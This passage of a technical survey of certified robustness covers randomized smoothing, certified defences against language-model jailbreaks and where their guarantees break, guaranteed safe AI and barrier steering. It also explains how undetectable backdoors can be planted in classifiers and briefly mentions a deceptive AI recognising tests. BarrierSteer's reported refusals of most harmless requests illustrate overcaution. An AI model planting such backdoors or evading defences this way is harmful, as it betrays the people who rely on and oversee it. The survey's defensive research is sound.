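Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of runs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say that certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, they replace most of these runs with samples from a simple approximation of the network's outputs, which makes certification up to 494 times as fast on small devices. But their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, so the certificate can be wrong more often than the stated error level if the approximation itself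 is poor.

### Large inputs

In an image with many pixels, the noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx194$, while the certified radius in the two-label example was 1.16. The radius is so much smaller because only the part of the noise that lies along $\delta$ hides the attacker's change, and this part has a standard deviation of 0.5. The base classifier has to recognise images with all the noise added, so it usually needs training on noisy images or a denoiser.

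The $\ell_2$ radius also gives weak protection against changes spread over every pixel. Changing each of $d$ values by $t$ gives a total change of length $t\sqrt d$. On the 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1.16 therefore covers changing every value by at most 0.003, which is less than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has a length of 1.74. Sun and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 8.8% at radius 1.75, whereas AD-CERT, which uses deterministic bounds designed for this kind of change, certifies 35.8%. The gap is much smaller at 2/255.

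Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into one of 56 by 56 and divides the noise by four. The larger image should therefore stay about as recognisable with four times the noise, which makes the certified radius four times as large. But the same visible alteration also has four times the ℓ2 norm in the larger image, so the larger radius covers no more visible change.

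### From pixels to tokens

Words are discrete, so smoothing for text hides or replaces tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the program keeps a random subset of $k$ tokens, masks the others, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and takes a vote over the classifications.

If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, any fragment that contains none of them is the same as before. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible subsets, and $\binom{N-r}{k}$ of them use only unaltered tokens. The chance that a random subset avoids every altered token is therefore

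$$\rho=\frac{\binom{N-r}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For a prompt of 100 tokens with 3 altered and 10 kept,

$$\rho=\frac{90\times89\times88}{100\times99\times98}\approx0.727$$

In the worst case, the attacker controls the answer on the other $1-\rho = 27.3\%$ of fragments. The winning label then keeps at least $p_A-(1-\rho)$ of the vote. This share must stay above one half, so $p_A$ must be above 77.3%.

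Since $p_A$ can't exceed 1, $\rho$ must be above one half. A single altered token appears in a fraction $k/N$ of the fragments, so a classifier that reads half the tokens or more cannot be certified against even one replacement. This is a severe restriction because many prompts make little sense with most of their words missing.

Masking leaves every remaining token in its original position, so this certificate covers only replacements. Deleting tokens instead of masking them extends the certificate to insertions and deletions, because texts of different lengths can be reduced to the same fragment. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion to certify any text classifier against a mixture of all three kinds of edit, again with a small error probability. It deletes more from longer texts, which usually remain understandable with more words missing.

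The method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to only roughly five more replacements, because each further replacement can multiply the number of possible texts by several million.

### Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM

A language model's answer has no fixed label, so researchers usually certify a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a prompt is harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which does this without random noise. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on versions with up to $d$ tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the erased versions is the original prompt, so the attack fails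 if the filter flags the original.

This guarantee covers added tokens but not replaced ones, so it does not apply when an attacker rewrites the whole prompt. It requires only that the filter flag the harmful prompt without the additions. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of a standard set of harmful prompts, so the certified detection rate is also 92%. With $d=20$ and additions only at the end, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts.

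The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt and $d=20$, additions at the end require 21 checks, one block anywhere requires about 2,000, and scattered tokens require more than $10^{20}$.

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) instead randomly change some characters in several copies of the prompt, have the model answer each copy, and return an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. They had found that changing 10% of the characters in strings produced by automated attacks often reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

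The SmoothLLM certificate assumes that an attack string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once $k$ or more of the string's characters have changed. Given $k$, the lengths and the amount of noise, the formula gives the probability that the vote blocks the attack. The certificate covers only strings already known to be fragile, not every string within some distance of a prompt, and the attacker chooses which string to use.

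Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters are changed, instead of dropping to zero. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. In their example, $k=6$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the defence randomly changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string. The attack then fails on a single altered copy of the prompt with probability at least 93%, and a vote among ten copies raises this above 99.99%.

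This is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from measurements on existing attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who searches for strings that survive scrambling would try to increase $\varepsilon$, and the formula does not limit how large it could become.

### Two language-model certificates from 2026

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply token masking to Llama 3. They keep the system prompt and chat template intact, mask part of the user's text, and fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments. Certification uses 100,000 fragments. The method is meant to cover up to $R$ replaced tokens in the user's text. The paper also lists insertions and deletions, but its proof compares texts position by position, and one insertion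 shifts every token after it.

The stated theorem is also wrong because its condition is too weak. It requires the gap between the two labels' probabilities to exceed $1-2\rho$, while the paper's proof requires a gap above $2-2\rho$. Suppose, for example, that the classifier flags every fragment of a harmful prompt, and the program keeps 70% of the tokens. The gap is 1, which exceeds the 0.4 that the theorem requires for one replacement. But if the classifier labels every fragment containing the attacker's new token "safe", 70% of the votes change and the attack succeeds.

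The next table compares the reported radii with the largest radius the proof could support, which is the largest $r$ for which $\rho$ can exceed one half. Accuracy is measured on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions where random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
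| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, which provides no certificate. At that setting the defence still reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is only a test against known attacks, and many defences with similar results later failed. A valid certificate against even four replacements would require keeping less than a fifth of the tokens, which would greatly reduce accuracy.

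In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss by filling the gaps with synonyms. The method first shortens the text to its most important words. It then makes many versions with random synonyms, discards those whose meaning seems to differ from the rest, and takes a vote. The certificate covers up to $t$ replaced words. Looking up synonyms takes less compute than filling the gaps with a language model, but the vote still requires many model runs.

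The certificate depends on further assumptions about the text and the model. Its bound multiplies the possible change in the vote, $1-\rho$, by a stability factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A smaller factor gives a larger radius, but counting votes on the original text cannot show that the factor holds for every word an attacker might choose. Masking makes fragments identical by removing the attacker's word, but a synonym of that word can still carry its meaning. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and replacing a word in the full text could change which words the method keeps.

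Some guarantees do not apply to any specified set of edits. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) scramble copies of a prompt, repair them by steps such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, and take a vote. They prove that the vote will almost certainly refuse a harmful prompt if the model refuses each repaired copy with a probability sufficiently above one half. For a vote among 100 copies to fail to refuse at most 0.1% of the time, that probability must be at least 69%. The result is correct, but it does not establish which attacks meet this condition. If an attacker finds a prompt for which the model refuses each repaired copy with a probability of only 40%, a vote among 101 copies lowers the chance of refusal to about 2%.

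## What a robustness proof leaves out

A valid certificate proves that a model satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. People can still be harmed if a dangerous input lies outside the set, the property doesn't capture the harm, or the deployed system differs from the one in the proof.

### Three gaps

Most image certificates cover only small changes to one photograph. A certificate that lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more. It also doesn't cover an overturned lorry, which may not resemble any certified photograph.

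Enlarging the set of inputs that a robustness proof covers can make the model worse, because the right answer may change within the set. For example, replacing one word turns "How do I treat an overdose?" into "How do I cause an overdose?". If a filter is certified to give the same verdict on the first question after any one-word replacement, it must treat both questions the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them.

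Robustness to small pixel changes can be written as one short formula, but nobody has a similar formula for "never helps cause large-scale harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a milder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the formula would need a detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

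Language models can translate plain-language rules into formal ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that these translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. For example, a rule against sending customer data outside a company might become a formula that checks only attachments. A verifier could then prove that an agent obeys the formula even if the agent pastes the data into the body of an email.

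Spacecraft illustrate the gap between a modelled system and the real one. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique from 2024, describes engineers using a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The guarantee covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Most proofs about neural networks also ignore rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which adds a smaller gap of the same kind.

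### Verification without a complete specification

In 2018 Christiano named complexity and specification as the two main obstacles to verifying advanced AI. For complexity, he hoped that developers could train models to be easy to verify and then prove only an undemanding property that the models satisfy by a wide margin. He also offered three ways around the specification problem, which at first seemed impossible to fix.

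One way to specify acceptable behaviour is to let a trusted overseer define it. A person can't be written into a formal proof, so developers would have to train a model of the overseer, and that model may itself be wrong. But it never has to run in deployment, so it can be far slower and more thorough than the system it evaluates. Verifying the faster system against this model would then transfer the model's reliability to it.

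Another approach uses amplification, which builds a stronger overseer out of a weaker one, for example by giving a person many copies of an AI assistant to consult. If developers have a trusted model of the person, they can assemble a trusted model of the person with assistants, verify the next assistant against it, and repeat. This process needs a trusted model to start from, and Christiano suggested beginning with a narrow range of questions, with weaker models, or with a simple, explicit core of reasoning that involves no human.

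Christiano's last idea doesn't need a written specification. A verifier can be seen as an attacker with extra powers. In linear relaxation, this attacker may set each uncertain ReLU to any value in its triangle, including values the network could never produce. If even this attacker can't cause a failure, no real one can, and the proof is much shorter than a list of all inputs. Christiano proposed extending the judge of catastrophes to assess these impossible attacks too, then training an attacker against it. This resembles latent adversarial training, and neither method would produce an ordinary certificate. Christiano said the result of his would instead have a "subtle statistical interpretation".

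He thought none of the three was satisfactory alone. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that specification still seemed like a deal-breaker, because people can't write down a good specification of what they want. He thought passing guarantees from one model to another might work in theory but would require too many resources. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, and an overseer is slow. Someone would also have to extend the overseer's judgements to every possible input.

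Christiano answered that the specification would need only somewhat more computation than the model, so the computation needed for verification would also increase only somewhat. Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio grows with the complexity of the environment. Christiano doubted that this holds in general, because verification may add little if some model close to any given model has the property and the task itself takes nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the computation required was not a clear obstruction.

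Image robustness has not turned out to be easy in Christiano's sense. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. For useful networks, however, robustness that a verifier can prove trades off against performance on the task, as shown by the lower accuracy of certified networks on unperturbed images.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover outcomes as well as outputs. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

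"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models range from a black-box simulator learned from data, through causal models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the low end for specifications, a group of people judge the system by intuition. Handwritten rules for narrow properties rank higher, and the top grade is a complete encoding of everything people might want.

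Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, partly because a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because structural engineers use their models to estimate how a bridge will behave and then add a safety margin.

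An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is the same formula as for repeated exposure, so the guarantee weakens just as quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the guarantee after 10,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in a million.

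They also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might choose. Finally, they argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can check them.

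According to the 2024 critique, nobody is likely to build good enough models soon. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter objected that the actual proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems achievable for a fixed list of sequences, but it would not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

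In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally planned to train specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that training to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

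The programme's aims had also changed by May 2026. It had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on this now looks less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Software is a sensible place to begin because its specifications are comparatively clear. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

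If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the other two components matter more. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to understand and check. A proof checker can reject a faulty AI-written proof, but not a valid proof of a theorem that wasn't worth proving.

### A safe region inside a language model

Developers can also try to learn the specification from examples. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, BarrierSteer, that does this with a language model's activations $h$. A small network learns a function $b(h)$ that should be positive when the answer is safe and negative when it isn't. People or other models judge the answers used for training, and every token in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe.

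As the model writes, the program adjusts its activations by the smallest amount that satisfies

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,b(h)$$

The closer the activations get to the edge of the safe region, where $b=0$, the more slowly $b$ may fall. In continuous time this implies $b(t)\ge b(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so activations that start inside the region never leave it. If they start outside, $b$ is negative and the same rule pushes them back toward it. Control engineers use such rules to keep robots away from obstacles.

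BarrierSteer has to learn its safety boundary from examples, whereas a robot's engineers know where the obstacles are. Tran and colleagues therefore state that their guarantee holds only if the learned boundary matches the intended meaning of safety. The guarantee covers the model's activations, and they say explicitly that it is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text. The mathematics is also valid only locally, because a language model moves in jumps from token to token.

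Their experiments confirm that the caution is necessary. Across four models, nine known attacks had average success rates between 6% and 51% without BarrierSteer and below 1.3% with it. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell to zero, but an adaptive attack on the same protected model still succeeded 53% of the time.

### Errors near almost every input

Some theoretical results suggest that any model will fail on some inputs close to ordinary ones. These results rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional shapes to have nearly all their volume close to any large part of the shape.

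*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves such a result for artificial data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so almost every point lies close to the equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the sphere. The arrangement that keeps its errors furthest from other points is a single cap around one pole. Even then, the median distance from a random point to the nearest error is only about

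$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

With 3,072 dimensions, as in a small colour photograph, and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.042, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Making the classifier ten million times more reliable on average, with an error rate of one in a billion, increases the distance only to 0.11, so its errors are about 2.6 times as far away.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the same kind of bound for noisy images. If a classifier is wrong on at least a fraction $\mu$ of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary, the worst case for randomized smoothing, is the best case here because it keeps the errors as far as possible from a typical noisy copy.

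*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to any concentrated space, where no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust.

These theorems assume an error rate above zero. Some related theorems do not, but they count any change of answer as a failure, not only wrong answers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of result. Under the broader definition, it is enough that each label covers less than half of the space. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a theorem of this type for classes that take up enough of the space. But the broader definition also counts some correct changes as failures, because even a perfect classifier changes its answer at the true boundary between two classes.

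All of this depends on the data being spread widely. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows how much. Suppose a classifier assigns one label to a region inside an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The points in that region that are more than $\epsilon$ from its edge fill at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the ball's volume, which is about $4\times10^{-14}$ for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $n=3{,}072$. Almost no point is safe if the data fill the ball evenly, but every point can be if the data all lie within that small remaining volume.

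Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how concentrated real datasets are and found that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers are weak. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The theorems are a good reason to distrust a low error rate as evidence of robustness, but they don't show that a robust image classifier is impossible.

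### Accuracy against robustness

Robustness can conflict with accuracy even when training is done correctly. In a standard example, with invented numbers, each input has one strong feature that indicates the right label 95% of the time and that small changes to the input can't alter. It also has 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 for one label and −0.05 for the other.

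A classifier that averages the weak features is wrong only about three times in ten million. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.1 makes one class look exactly like the other, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. No classifier gets the best of both, because for one with an ordinary error rate $\delta$,

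$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Accuracy and robustness conflict when the data contain no feature that is both reliable and hard to alter. People recognise photographs accurately despite tiny pixel changes, so photographs presumably contain such features. Robust image classifiers may therefore lose accuracy largely because of the training methods or the demands of the proof.

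With language models, the trade-off usually appears as needless refusals. BarrierSteer's parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly it steers the model. Tran and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the small model Qwen2-1.5B and measured the effect.

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
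| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

At the strongest setting, the model refuses three-quarters of harmless requests that merely look risky, and attacks still sometimes succeed.

### Undetectable backdoors

The discussion so far has assumed an honest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

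Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. The bank could find the checker by inspecting the network, but it still could not feasibly find an input that triggers the override. Adversarial training would not work here for the same reason it does not work against a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048.

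The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for a simple type of network whose first layer is a set of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm exactly but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. No efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, yet adding the key to any input reverses the network's answer. This backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key.

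Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, since a network in which every input has an adversarial example can look identical to a robust one. The roadblock limits a verifier's completeness but not its soundness. A sound verifier will never certify the backdoored network, so any certificate it issues is still valid. But it can't regularly certify the honest version either, because anyone could then use it to tell the two apart. So if honest training usually produces networks that a verifier can certify, as IBP training does, nobody can hide this kind of backdoor within the certified radius. The signature construction works for every training method, but it is undetectable only to testers who can't look inside the network.

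Smoothing also neutralises backdoors triggered by small input changes, because its theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. A company that knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes. The bank could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this works only if the company doesn't also choose the training method.

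An attacker who can only corrupt training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who control only the labels of a model's training examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure must learn which inputs are triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, both sides could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn one based on a hard cryptographic problem. The defender still has to obtain the examples, which may be difficult if triggers are rare.

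### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some of these limits depend on how the data are distributed, and others on the difficulty of certain computations. The second group had to be re-examined after OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis was that the hardest 3-SAT problems with $n$ variables take time exponential in $n$. Any assumption that implies the hypothesis is therefore also false.

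| Result | What it depends on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors lie near most inputs | Widely spread data and, in most versions, an error rate above zero | None |
| Accuracy conflicts with robustness | Data without a feature that is both reliable and hard to alter | None |
| Exact verification is NP-complete | Nothing unproved, but it rules out fast methods only if P ≠ NP | The result stands, and P versus NP is still open |
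| Signature backdoor | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Only the strongest versions of the assumption fail |
| Hidden backdoor in a cosine network | Hardness of finding short vectors in lattices | No known contradiction |
| Hidden backdoor in a ReLU network | Hardness of finding a planted pattern in random data | No known contradiction |
| Poisoned labels can't hide a trigger rule | A defender with enough labelled examples | None |

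The backdoor results still hold because they assume only that no polynomial-time method breaks the cryptography. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow. For example, one that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps would need about $2^{100}$ steps for 1,000 variables. The planted-pattern assumption never required exponential difficulty, since researchers already knew a method much faster than exponential.

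The strongest assumptions about one-way functions failed. If computing a function on $n$ bits takes a number of operations proportional to $n$, reversing the function amounts to solving a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is also proportional to $n$, so reversing it can no longer require exponential time. Someone planting a signature backdoor might therefore need a longer key.

The refutation removes one reason to believe that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. It doesn't immediately provide a faster verifier, because translating a large network into 3-SAT can produce an enormous number of variables.

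## What error-correcting codes teach about defence

Developers who cannot prove that a model never fails can still try redundancy, adding spare information or components so that the system recovers from some errors. Hard disks, phones and spacecraft all depend on it. Coding theory, the mathematics behind redundancy, gives exact limits on how many errors a design can withstand, and these limits depend heavily on whether the errors happen by chance or an opponent chooses them.

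### Codewords and distance

A sender can transmit a single bit over a noisy line by sending 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. These two strings are codewords, the only strings the sender transmits. A receiver who gets 010 can assume that the sender meant 000, the nearest codeword.

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The name honours Richard Hamming, who published a founding paper on such codes in 1950. The distance $d$ of a whole code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords, which is 3 in this example. A code of distance $d$ corrects every pattern of up to

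$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that $t$ errors turn the codeword $c$ into the string $r$. If another codeword $c'$ were also within $t$ changes of $r$, someone could get from $c$ to $c'$ in at most $2t\le d-1$ changes. But codewords are at least $d$ changes apart, so $c$ is the only codeword that close to $r$.

Detecting errors takes less distance than correcting them. Up to $d-1$ errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect them even when it is unclear which codeword was sent.

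Hamming found codes that need far fewer extra bits than repetition. His best-known code adds three check bits to four data bits. Any two of its 16 codewords differ in at least three places, so it can correct any single error. It uses seven bits, while sending the data three times would take twelve.

### Chance errors and chosen errors

Hamming's guarantee is a worst-case one, because it holds for every pattern of up to $t$ errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon had studied a gentler problem, in which each bit flips independently with probability $p$ and the receiver only has to be right with probability close to 1. The highest possible rate, in data bits per transmitted bit, is then

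$$C=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The channel's capacity is 0.53 when 10% of the bits flip, 0.19 at 25% and 0.03 at 40%. It stays above zero until half the bits flip, at which point the received bits carry no information about the sent bits.

Chosen errors are much harder to withstand. Take a code with $M$ codewords of length $N$. In any one position, the largest number of pairs differ when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1. Even then, only a fraction $M/(2(M-1))$ of the pairs differ. Adding up over all positions gives Plotkin's bound:

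$$d\le\frac N2\cdot\frac{M}{M-1}$$

A binary code has a positive rate if the data remain a fixed share of the transmission as messages get longer. Such a code has so many codewords that its minimum distance $d$, the number of positions in which the two closest codewords differ, can hardly exceed half the codeword length. The receiver can therefore be sure of recovering the message only if an adversary flips less than a quarter of the bits.

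A code can also handle random errors well while offering almost no protection against errors chosen by an opponent. Suppose a sender transmits each bit of a 100-bit message five times, and the receiver takes a majority vote on each group of five. If 1% of the 500 transmitted bits flip at random, about five will be wrong, but the receiver will still recover the whole message 99.9% of the time. An opponent can corrupt the message every time by flipping three of the five copies of a single bit. An engineer who tested this system only with random noise would measure its reliability under that noise correctly, but would learn nothing about how it performs against an opponent.

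The sender and receiver can restore some of the protection by shuffling the 500 bits in a random order that only they know. An opponent who doesn't know the order has about a one in 20,000 chance of landing three flips in the same group. This works only while the order stays secret, and an opponent who can keep trying and watch the results may learn enough to get around it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

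The receiver in these examples never makes a mistake. In a 1956 paper, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part of it sometimes failed, including the parts that correct errors. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) summarises his answer. The builder replaces each logic gate with a block of several gates that carry three copies of every value and take majority votes. The gates that take the votes can also fail. The builder then replaces every gate inside the block with another such block, and so on.

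A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that one faulty part never makes a block fail, but that any of $A$ pairs of faulty parts can. If each part fails independently with probability $p$, the block fails with probability at most $Ap^2$. Repeating the construction $k$ times gives a failure probability of at most

$$p_k=\frac{(Ap)^{2^k}}{A}$$

With an illustrative $A$ of 20 and parts that fail 1% of the time, one round of replacement lowers the bound on the failure rate to 0.2%, two rounds lower it to 0.008% and three to about one in eight million. But if the parts fail 10% of the time, $Ap$ is 2 and the bound gets worse with every round. So if the parts' failure rate is below a threshold, a builder can make the machine as reliable as desired by adding rounds. Zlokapa and colleagues cite a threshold of about 9% for machines made of one common kind of gate.

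A single voter at the end would fail as often as any other gate, so the machine has to keep its answer on a bundle of wires. The answer counts as correct if most of the wires carry the right value.

The calculation needs the failures to be independent. With three components that each fail 1% of the time and a perfect voter, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx0.03\%$$

Now add a fault that makes all of them fail together on 0.5% of inputs:

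| Components voting | Independent failures only | With a shared fault on 0.5% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.50003% |

The shared fault causes about 94% of the failures in a three-way vote. The failure rate stays above 0.5% no matter how many components the builder adds.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming applies von Neumann's idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system also used two programs and turned its signals red if they disagreed. Two programs can detect a failure but can't correct it, so both designs relied on having a safe action to take when the programs disagreed.

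*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment to find out whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of an extensively tested reference program.

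Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on some inputs, as many as eight versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their average rate, the chance of seeing this even once in a million inputs would have been less than one in a trillion. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

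Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and pointed to their own experiments, which had turned out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, though they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually hard. They also found no sign that the critics had ever tested for independence.

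One experiment on the critics' side found only one pair of identical faults among 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, not faults. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. The failures were linked by what the programs computed for those inputs, not by any particular faulty line. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 new programs and also rejected independence, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

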